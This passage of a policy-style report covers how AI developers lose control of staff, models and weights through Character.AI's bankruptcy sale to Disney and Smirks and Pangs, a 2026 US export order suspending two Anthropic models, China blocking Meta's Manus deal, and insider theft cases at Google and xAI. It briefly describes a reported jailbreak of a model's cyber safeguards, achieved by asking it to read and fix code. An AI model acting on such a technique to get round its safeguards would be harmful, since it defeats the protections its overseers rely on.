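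Disney expects to pay the 66 people $180 million over three years, nine times its $20 million bid for a licence to the technology. Laughing Place's *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees* reports a further $30 million retention pool for those who stay. Without the pool, each person would receive about $2.7 million on average, far below the roughly $32 million that Microsoft was ready to spend on each of OpenAI's staff. In both cases, the buyer valued know-how well above anything a court could sell. Dick (2026) writes that the value in AI bankruptcies can depend on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it, while in many other bankruptcies the physical assets stay in place.

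Lending the staff back is the most useful part of the arrangement for any developer that expects to lose its people. The departing staff had secure jobs, so they had no reason to spend their last weeks at Character.AI looking for work. They also kept the service running after they resigned, which the 20 or so remaining employees could hardly have done alone.

But the arrangement also meant that many of the people who ran Character.AI's systems worked for Disney, while its new chief executive, Colin Adams, was responsible for the models and the chat records. Those staff presumably needed the same access as before, including to models and records that Disney was not buying. Adams could hold Disney to a contract, but he could not give its employees orders as their employer. A frontier developer that accepted the same help from a competitor would be letting the competitor's staff handle its weights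 every day.

Disney also insisted on completing the licence through a bankruptcy court. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that court filings cite Character.AI's shrinking cash and its legal and regulatory risks as the reasons. Google's experience suggests why Disney wanted a judge involved, since Google had relied on being a separate company and was sued anyway. Disney could ask the court for an order stating in advance that its deal was not a merger and that Character.AI would remain responsible for its own obligations.

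John Newman, a law professor and former deputy head of competition enforcement at the US Federal Trade Commission, criticised the structure of the Disney deal. He told reporters that decades of corporate law exist to stop buyers from taking a company's assets and leaving its liabilities behind, but that those protections were not designed for a deal structured this way. The deal's defenders can reply that Character.AI had found no buyer willing to take on the liabilities, and that its creditors would probably have received less from a company with no staff and no cash.

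### From the filing to the auction

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company put both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). It said it would wind the platform down if nobody offered to keep it running.

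Character.AI had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose $21 million to $24 million in the 80 days between the filing and the planned closing of the sales, more than Disney was offering. The losses should have fallen once Disney took over most of the payroll. Even so, a company in this position cannot wait long for a better bid, and a frontier developer with far larger computing bills could wait even less.

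Disney's offer made it the "stalking horse", the first bidder, whose price sets the minimum for an auction. The $20 million included $7.5 million it had already paid, with the other $12.5 million due at closing. If outbid, Disney would recover its deposit and collect a fee. It bid for a permanent, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's code, documentation and patents, including its training infrastructure and its tools for moderating content and estimating users' ages. The licence did not cover finished conversational models, training data, user data or the existing apps. Disney therefore did not plan to take over the models that had caused the trouble, although it had hired the people who ran them.

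At the first hearing, on 14 October, a lawyer for 40 state attorneys general asked Judge Brendan Shannon to protect users' chat histories, many of which came from children. The states were also negotiating a settlement with Character.AI and did not want a new owner to repeat what had happened. Fay replied that nobody had yet made an offer for the user data or the chatbot business.

The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that monitors bankruptcy cases, then raised its own objections. *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported on 28 October that the Trustee believed the judge had to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on a sale of personal data.

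The states' other main complaint was that Disney's hiring had worsened rival bidders' chances, since they would be competing for tools whose makers already worked for Disney. To address this, the sale terms let a winning bidder interview certain former employees and make offers to up to 80 per cent of them. Disney chose which employees were on the list, however. An auction could transfer a licence to the highest bidder, but the employees would have to agree to move, and experts doubted that people would change employers twice within a few months.

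On 4 November Shannon approved the bidding rules over these objections. According to Realtid, he did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, and left those for separate consideration. Two weeks later the attorneys general asked him to stop the Disney sale. They argued that Disney had secured the deal before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*).

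Meanwhile, a buyer had appeared for the rest of the business, but its backer was not publicly named at first. After a court filing identified the backer as an affiliate of the investment firm Octave, Shannon said on 24 November that he would approve the buyer's $10 million offer as the minimum bid for some of the other assets, according to Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*. The backer's identity would matter far more if the sale included frontier weights, especially if the money came from abroad.

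Character.AI announced the auction's result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by Octave, won the platform, the brand and the AI models. It bid $24.7 million in cash, CNA reported, and other benefits brought the total to more than $32 million. Immersive Holdings has the right to buy the platform if that sale falls through. Disney won its licence and some of Character.AI's legal claims for the $20 million it had originally offered.

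Disney won at its opening price, which is consistent with the states' complaint that rivals never had a fair chance. But a non-exclusive licence to a failed company's tools, without the people who wrote them, may not have attracted other buyers anyway. Bidding for the platform was more competitive, since the cash price ended at almost two and a half times the $10 million minimum, though the two offers may not have covered the same assets.

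| Asset or obligation | Where it goes if the court approves both sales |
|---|---|
| 66 of 86 employees | Disney, which hired them before the bankruptcy |
| Code, training infrastructure and safety tools | Disney receives a permanent, non-exclusive licence |
| AI models, apps, website and brand | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adult users' accounts and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts and data of users under 18 | Excluded from the sale |
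| Lawsuits over past conduct | Character Technologies, the bankrupt company |

Neither sale is final. Shannon has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December and could reject the sales or require changes. Character.AI expects to close them around 31 December. If Disney's five months of help run from 18 September, they will end in mid-February, about seven weeks after closing. Smirks and Pangs would then have to run the service with the remaining staff and anyone it can hire. It is unclear whether Disney must keep helping once the platform has a new owner.

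### Model weights as property of the bankrupt company

Courts have almost no precedent for selling AI models in bankruptcy, according to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (June 2026), published by the US law firm Morgan Lewis. The best-known earlier failure, that of the London company Builder.ai, mainly involved allegations that it had exaggerated its AI capabilities. Lawyers therefore have to work from general rules.

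When a US company files for bankruptcy, section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code places nearly all of its property and legal rights in an "estate", which is used to repay creditors as far as possible. The estate gets only the rights the company had. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, distinguishes companies that adapt a licensed model, which may have valuable adapted weights but no right to sell them, from companies that send requests to another company's model, which have only a contract for access. The article deliberately excludes companies that both develop a model and provide it to customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ownership of the weights should be simpler for these companies because they trained the models themselves, but their investors and cloud hosts may hold rights that a sale cannot remove.

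The law has no special category for weights. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide from another law firm, Baker Donelson, a company normally protects them as trade secrets, if it can protect them at all. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The guide warns that a failing company may struggle to prove it took those steps, because it has often cut its security staff and budget by then.

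Poor security can therefore cost creditors money as well as endanger the public. If a departing engineer copies the weights to a home computer, a court may ask whether the company had monitored its systems and cancelled old accounts. If the weights then appear on the internet, a buyer has little secrecy left to pay for. Even creditors who care nothing about AI safety have a financial reason to keep paying the people who guard the weights, and a judge could approve that spending to preserve the estate's value.

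Licences create another difficulty. A bankrupt company can usually transfer a useful contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids it. Section 365(c) makes an exception where other law would let the other party refuse to deal with anyone else, and courts have generally applied it to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. The federal appeals courts disagree about how far the exception goes. Character.AI filed in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. That court applies the hypothetical test, under which a company that the law would prevent from transferring a licence without consent cannot formally keep the licence in bankruptcy either, even if it has no plans to transfer it.

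A company whose product depends on a privately licensed model could therefore fail because the licensor refused to cooperate or asked for too much money. The danger is smaller for a company using published weights, since a buyer can download the base model again under its public terms. But Baker Donelson notes that some of those terms set conditions, such as a limit on monthly users, and that a sale may require renegotiation.

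Different rules apply when the bankrupt company granted the licence. Section 365(n) lets a customer keep its rights to licensed intellectual property if the bankrupt company abandons the contract, provided the customer keeps paying. Baker Donelson thinks that a licence to weights held as trade secrets would probably qualify, and that these rights generally survive a sale. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft could therefore probably keep using the models it had licensed, whoever bought the company. The buyer would own the weights but would not have sole custody of them. A customer that only has the right to send requests to a model might not have this protection.

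The sale takes place under section 363, which lets a company sell assets free of many old debts and claims if the court approves. These sales are attractive partly because they are fast, but the seller has to show the assets to strangers to find a buyer. In the 2025 sale of Epic, a children's reading service, bankers contacted 117 possible buyers, and 58 signed confidentiality agreements, according to ElevenFlo. Nobody could safely give 58 parties copies of a frontier model to inspect. A seller could instead let them test the model on its own machines, but it would need engineers to supervise the tests. The winning bidder for Epic was a subsidiary of a Chinese company, and the Justice Department raised the possibility of a national security review only at the last minute.

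In Chapter 11, a company's existing managers normally keep running it and controlling the weights, with the same passwords and access lists, unless the court appoints a trustee to replace them. The court did so in the Epic case, and Jenner & Block reported that the trustee's first priority was to secure the technology and restrict access to it.

### Which safety duties survive

Filing for bankruptcy stops most lawsuits and debt collection against a company, but governments can still enforce public safety and other regulations. According to the National Law Review, a state can continue to seek an injunction, a court order to stop or change some conduct, but cannot collect a money judgment from the estate. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can therefore argue that Character.AI must fix its chatbots now, even if any fine has to wait with the other debts. The cost of complying is not a sufficient defence.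 In *Penn Terra* (1984), an appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental order even though the bankrupt company had to pay for the work.

Two other environmental cases help show when a safety duty becomes an ordinary debt. In *Torwico* (1993), the court held that bankruptcy could not erase a company's duty to deal with a continuing hazard. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the debtor had lost possession of the polluted site and could no longer clean it up himself, so the state was in effect asking him for money. The Supreme Court held that bankruptcy could erase this obligation.

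Selling the platform may move Character.AI from one position towards the other. While it runs the chatbots, an order to make them safer has an obvious effect. After the sale, the old company will have neither the models nor most of the people who could change them, so any order will have to apply to Smirks and Pangs to be useful. No court has yet applied the environmental cases to model weights in this way, but states would be wise to settle the question before the sale closes.

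Buyers in bankruptcy receive considerable protection from claims over the seller's past conduct. In a 2003 case, an appeals court allowed the airline TWA to be sold free of employees' discrimination claims. Disney wants similar protection and has made a court order granting it a condition of closing. Its draft order would bar covered claims by government authorities as well as private parties, but it would not protect Disney from claims over its own later use of the technology. In the General Motors bankruptcy, a court distinguished between claims inherited from the old company and claims about the new owner's own conduct. If a Disney chatbot harmed a child in 2027, Disney would be responsible, even if Character.AI's engineers had written much of the code.

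An injunction against the seller may also bind whoever buys the software, depending on its wording, the law behind it and the buyer's relationship with the seller. Kentucky has asked for an order covering Character.AI's successors, but the request alone does not bind them. It is safer to write specific duties, such as age checks or a minimum standard of monitoring, into the sale order while the buyer still needs the judge's approval.

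A frontier developer's voluntary commitments would be the easiest to lose. If a company has promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to keep its weights at a certain level of security, a buyer can probably drop the promise unless a law, a contract or the sale order requires the buyer to keep it. The Bankruptcy Code has a special protection for promises about personal data, which became important when a genetic testing company failed in 2025, but none for promises about model safety.

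### 23andMe and the sale of sensitive data

23andMe analysed its customers' saliva to tell them about their ancestry and health risks. It had more than 15 million customers when it went bankrupt. Hackers had already obtained information on millions of its customers in 2023. Stolen genetic data, like a copied set of weights, is still usable years later, and people cannot change it as they would a password.

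The pharmaceutical company Regeneron won the first auction in May 2025 with a bid of $256 million and promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policies. More than two dozen states sued to stop the sale, arguing that genetic information was not ordinary property. The court reopened the bidding, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up that month, won with $305 million (KIOS, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe*, 2025). TTAM promised better privacy policies and said customers could still delete their data.

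Judge Brian Walsh approved the deal in June 2025 and wrote that it involved selling customer data "only in a technical sense". A lawyer for Oregon accepted this because the same management would run the company under the same privacy and security rules. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed the sale. The second auction raised $49 million more than the first, so the states' objections did not cost the creditors money in this case.

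Under section 363(b)(1), a bankrupt company may sell personal information if its privacy policy on the day of filing allows the sale. Otherwise, the court must appoint an ombudsman and hold a hearing, and it cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break another law. According to Baker Donelson, the court in the 23andMe case held that state privacy laws still apply and that the formal policy counts, rather than everything a company once wrote on its website.

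Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts and voice recordings in a sale of the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company can therefore argue that it needs no ombudsman, which the US Trustee disputes. It has also made a partial concession to the states by excluding the accounts of users under 18. Adult users' conversations will go to Smirks and Pangs so that people can keep using their accounts. The company denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. In this respect the transaction resembles 23andMe's, where the records also stayed with the service that had collected them.

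Character.AI has less continuity than 23andMe had. Wojcicki had run 23andMe for years and was buying back a business she understood. Character.AI's founders now work for Google, its last permanent leader before the crisis works for Disney, and the buyer of its platform is a new company. Few failed developers will have a founder who can pay $305 million and has the states' confidence.

The sale terms exclude children's accounts, but the models may still contain some of the children's information. Futurism recalled that Character.AI and its investors once promoted the company's practice of training its models on users' conversations. Deleting a chat record does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. If any of the models going to Smirks and Pangs were trained on children's chats, the buyer will receive traces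 of those chats in the weights. A privacy ombudsman would need to ask what each model was trained on, and the people best able to answer may now work for Disney or Google.

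## Anthropic in June 2026: a government order that shut out staff

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to keep two of its newest models away from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order took effect at once and lasted 18 days. Anthropic lost control over who could use these models even though it was neither short of money nor divided. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors had just valued the company at $965 billion and that it had filed confidentially to list its shares.

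### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

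On Thursday evening Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. Eastern time call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

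The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's leaders could be reached. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claimed that the company had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

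The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models to any country or any "foreign person", wherever located, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

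Anthropic could switch off its own service, but it depended on its cloud hosts to cut off access through theirs. Amazon's cloud business said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Amazon had little reason to refuse, since its own complaint had started the affair. A host that disagreed with the order, or had nobody on duty on a Friday night, could have left Anthropic in breach of it.

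Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Taken literally, these terms let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still barred them from Fable 5, the version built for the public. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day.

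By then Amodei, whom the administration disliked, was reportedly no longer leading the negotiations, though he remained chief executive. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5* reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder, had taken over and that Lutnick addressed the letter of 26 June to Brown. A succession plan should therefore name a second person to deal with the government, as well as one to run the company.

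### Why showing someone technology can count as an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what goods and technical information American companies may send abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the law treats the company as having sent the file to India. The reasoning is that people can take home what they have learned, and customs inspections can't detect it.

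The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), wherever they were born. According to The Express Tribune, Reuters named three prominent Anthropic employees who were born abroad (Chris Olah, Andrej Karpathy and Amanda Askell) but could not determine their citizenship, and Anthropic would not comment on whether such staff would lose access. Anthropic's public description of the order referred to "any foreign national", which may have alarmed some green-card holders whom the order did not affect.

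Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but applying one to every foreign person in the world was unprecedented. Such letters need no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that they also need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

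### The dispute over the order's legality

Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered Britons and Canadians. Commerce also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that law's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked for the facts behind the alleged military-intelligence risk. Kessler's answer in July concerned the usual procedure for "is informed" letters and did not settle whether the separate procedure for emerging technology also applied.

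Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a chatbot probably does not involve an export at all. Users exchange text with the model and never see its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release of it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it.

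The government has two plausible replies. The first is that enough access to a model gradually amounts to a copy, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay argues that there is no reason to treat the equally laborious extraction of a model's abilities differently. The second reply, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon is itself controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

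Barring staff from the weights is much easier to defend. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving an employee access to them is probably a release. A developer might still argue that weights are closer to object code, since people cannot read them either, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk. The government's legal position is therefore strongest against the employees who handle the weights, who are the staff a developer most needs to keep.

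Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a complete win for customers might not have helped Anthropic's foreign engineers. A future administration could limit an order to the weights, leave the public service running and expect far fewer complaints.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, the order was a last resort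 against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

Anthropic had helped to make this case by holding back an earlier Mythos model in April because of its hacking abilities, and by promoting Fable 5 partly for the safeguards that kept those abilities out of reach. A government that believed Anthropic's warnings had reason to take a report of failing safeguards seriously. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive for this reason, and says that officials who suspect foreigners can reach a dangerous capability should stop the access before arguing about the technical details.

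Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, and a source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

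Anthropic's later tests supported its technical point. It reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, so others can repeat the work. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Kessler testified that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and he pointed to a testing centre within Commerce. Outsiders cannot compare the two assessments without the details of the government's.

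The government had a reasonable case for a short pause while somebody checked Amazon's findings, but a weaker case for including Anthropic's staff. A jailbreak matters because it gives outsiders abilities that the safeguards are supposed to block, but employees who test or operate the model may already have legitimate access to those abilities. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee, but the public dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards, and neither side alleged that any employee had misused the models.

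### Jobs that a nationality rule can empty

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and the other large AI developers are foreign nationals. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers at Anthropic need the models for their jobs. Managers' explanations changed several times, and one employee asked colleagues whether anyone knew what to believe, according to New York Times reporting relayed in NDTV's *“What To Believe?” US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

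Anthropic has not explained how it covered the affected roles. Its two public statements do not give the number of employees who lost access or specify whether they lost access to the weights as well as the finished models. Some work on the models clearly continued, because within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed for this kind of repair. Before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards, so it may have had citizens and green-card holders to spare, though this is a guess. A smaller developer could not count on the same reserve.

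Switching the models off for everyone also made the staffing gap easier to manage. With no customers using Fable 5, nobody had to monitor its traffic for misuse around the clock. The weights were still on disk and had to be guarded. If Commerce had restricted only the weights, Anthropic would have had to keep serving the public with fewer people able to maintain the system.

Roles depend on the model to different degrees. A narrow order covering the weights and a broad one covering any use of the model would probably affect them as follows:

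| Role | What the person needs | Order covering the weights | Order covering any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of weight storage | Permission to read, move or delete the files | Barred | Barred |
| Engineer who runs the service | Control of the servers that load the weights | Barred if the account can read the weights | Barred if the work involves using the model |
| Safeguards researcher | The ability to send the model test requests | Can continue | Barred |
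| Monitor of customer misuse | Alerts and records of conversations | Can continue | Unclear, since the records contain the model's answers |
| Analyst of access logs | Records of who opened or copied the files | Can continue | Can continue |

Suppose a developer requires two of its three storage administrators to approve every change. If two in five of its technical staff are foreign persons, and it chose the administrators without regard to nationality, an order like Lutnick's has about a 35 per cent chance of leaving fewer than two administrators in place. With five administrators, and two approvals still required, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The developer can check beforehand which administrators such an order would bar, rather than rely on chance.

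### What a developer can prepare

A developer first needs a record, organized by role, of who can read the weights, who can use the model, and how many people in each role are neither citizens nor permanent residents. US employers already check every employee's right to work, so they have much of this information for staff, though not for customers, but they seldom connect it to their access lists. The record should show legal status rather than birthplace, which is irrelevant to the rule, and very few people should be able to see it.

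Indirect access is easy to overlook. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to Anthropic's customers, recommends tracing every internal tool and automated agent that could pass a request to a restricted model, and keeping records of when the company suspended access. A developer needs to do the same, because an engineer with no account on the new model may still reach it through a coding assistant that switched to the latest version overnight.

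Each role that protects the weights also needs at least one deputy whom a nationality order would not bar. The deputy should already have working credentials and take a regular shift, so that they know the job before an order arrives. Separate accounts for weights, test requests and logs would let a barred administrator keep doing the work the order does not cover. Without them, the company has to suspend the administrator's whole account, and it may lose a night-shift analyst just because her login also opened the model.

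A developer could also draft a licence application for its most important foreign staff before it needs one. Anthropic's employees regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, through the same letter that restored it to approved customers. Commerce might have dealt with the employees separately and sooner if it had been given a list of their names, their duties and the controls on their access, though it is uncertain whether Lutnick would have been willing to do so.

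Telling foreign researchers that they each need an American deputy may make them wonder how long they will be welcome. Kahn quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that the order would send Chinese-born researchers back to China. US law also restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin, so a company should not respond by hiring only Americans. It can truthfully explain the deputies as cover for illness, resignation and travel, and give citizens deputies as well.

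### China and the sale of Manus

A state can also control technology and staff by controlling who buys a company. In April 2026, China ruled against Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. A reader of Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter, commented that China controls "exits" as well as exports because it now treats a company's staff, models and technical plans as national assets.

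The US government cut off some Anthropic employees' access to the company's models but left both the models and the employees where they were. The Chinese government, by contrast, objected to a foreign owner acquiring both the technology and the people who understood it. Neither government used the power, included in some proposals for failed developers, to take ownership of the technology.

It is less clear whether China also restricted where Manus's founders could travel. A travel ban would be a much stronger measure than blocking a sale, because a founder who can leave can rebuild much of the company's work from memory for a new employer. Blocking a sale also works poorly once the two companies have begun to share their work. Officials can order the buyer to return the shares and delete the code, but its engineers will remember what they saw.

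A ruling like this can take away one way of rescuing a developer in trouble. OpenAI's staff could have gone to Microsoft. Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers went to Google in 2024, and most of its remaining staff went to Disney in 2026. Microsoft, Google and Disney are all American, so none of their offers depended on a government letting people and technology leave the country. If a failing developer's only willing buyer is foreign, its home government may block the sale, through a ruling like this or a security review of the buyer, after the money has run out and while its engineers are already looking for other jobs.

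## Departing insiders and the security levels meant to stop them

The order against Anthropic sorted employees by legal status, and it would not have covered Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google. He became a lawful permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, so the deemed-export rule treated him like his American colleagues. A jury has since found that he stole Google's trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses its former engineer Xuechen Li of something similar, but no court has decided whether he did it. Neither case is reported to involve the weights of a finished frontier model.

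### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its chips train and run large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing with Rongshu, a young Chinese company, a job as its chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

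Google had many of the usual defences. It logged employees' file transfers, had software and human analysts look for suspicious patterns, and limited access to these secrets to employees whose work required them, including Ding. Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when he uploaded more files. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

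Google learned about Zhisuan three days later, when it found out that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop remotely, searched his past activity on its network and found the earlier uploads. The FBI made its first search on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google therefore took 19 months to find the first upload, although its own records covered the whole period. Nobody had a reason to search that far back until news arrived from outside the company. The interview on 8 December was a missed chance. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Those dates would mean he downloaded it after signing the statement that he had deleted it.

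The estimate of how much he took grew from more than 500 files in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from February 2025. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. The material described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. It would have helped somebody build a data centre for training models, but it did not include a trained model. Prosecutors quoted Zhisuan's pitch that the company had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

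On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that he never meant to use the documents for his company or for China. One told the jury that Ding had spent months apparently planning things he never carried out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

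Judge Vince Chhabria partly agreed. On 20 August he threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven trade-secret counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, but the judge called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reported the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported it as $2,500.

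Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

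More than two and a half years passed between Google's discovery and the sentence. Courts can punish an insider and perhaps discourage others, but they work too slowly to recover a file before somebody uses it.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI sued Li in a federal court in California on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's law on computer access, and fraud.

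By xAI's account, Li was one of its first engineers, sold about $7 million of his shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that when xAI confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets about its Grok model and tried to hide the theft. heise online's *No plausible claim* reported that he allegedly admitted taking all of xAI's source code. Source code is the text of a company's programs, including those that train and run its models, and is separate from the weights that training produces.

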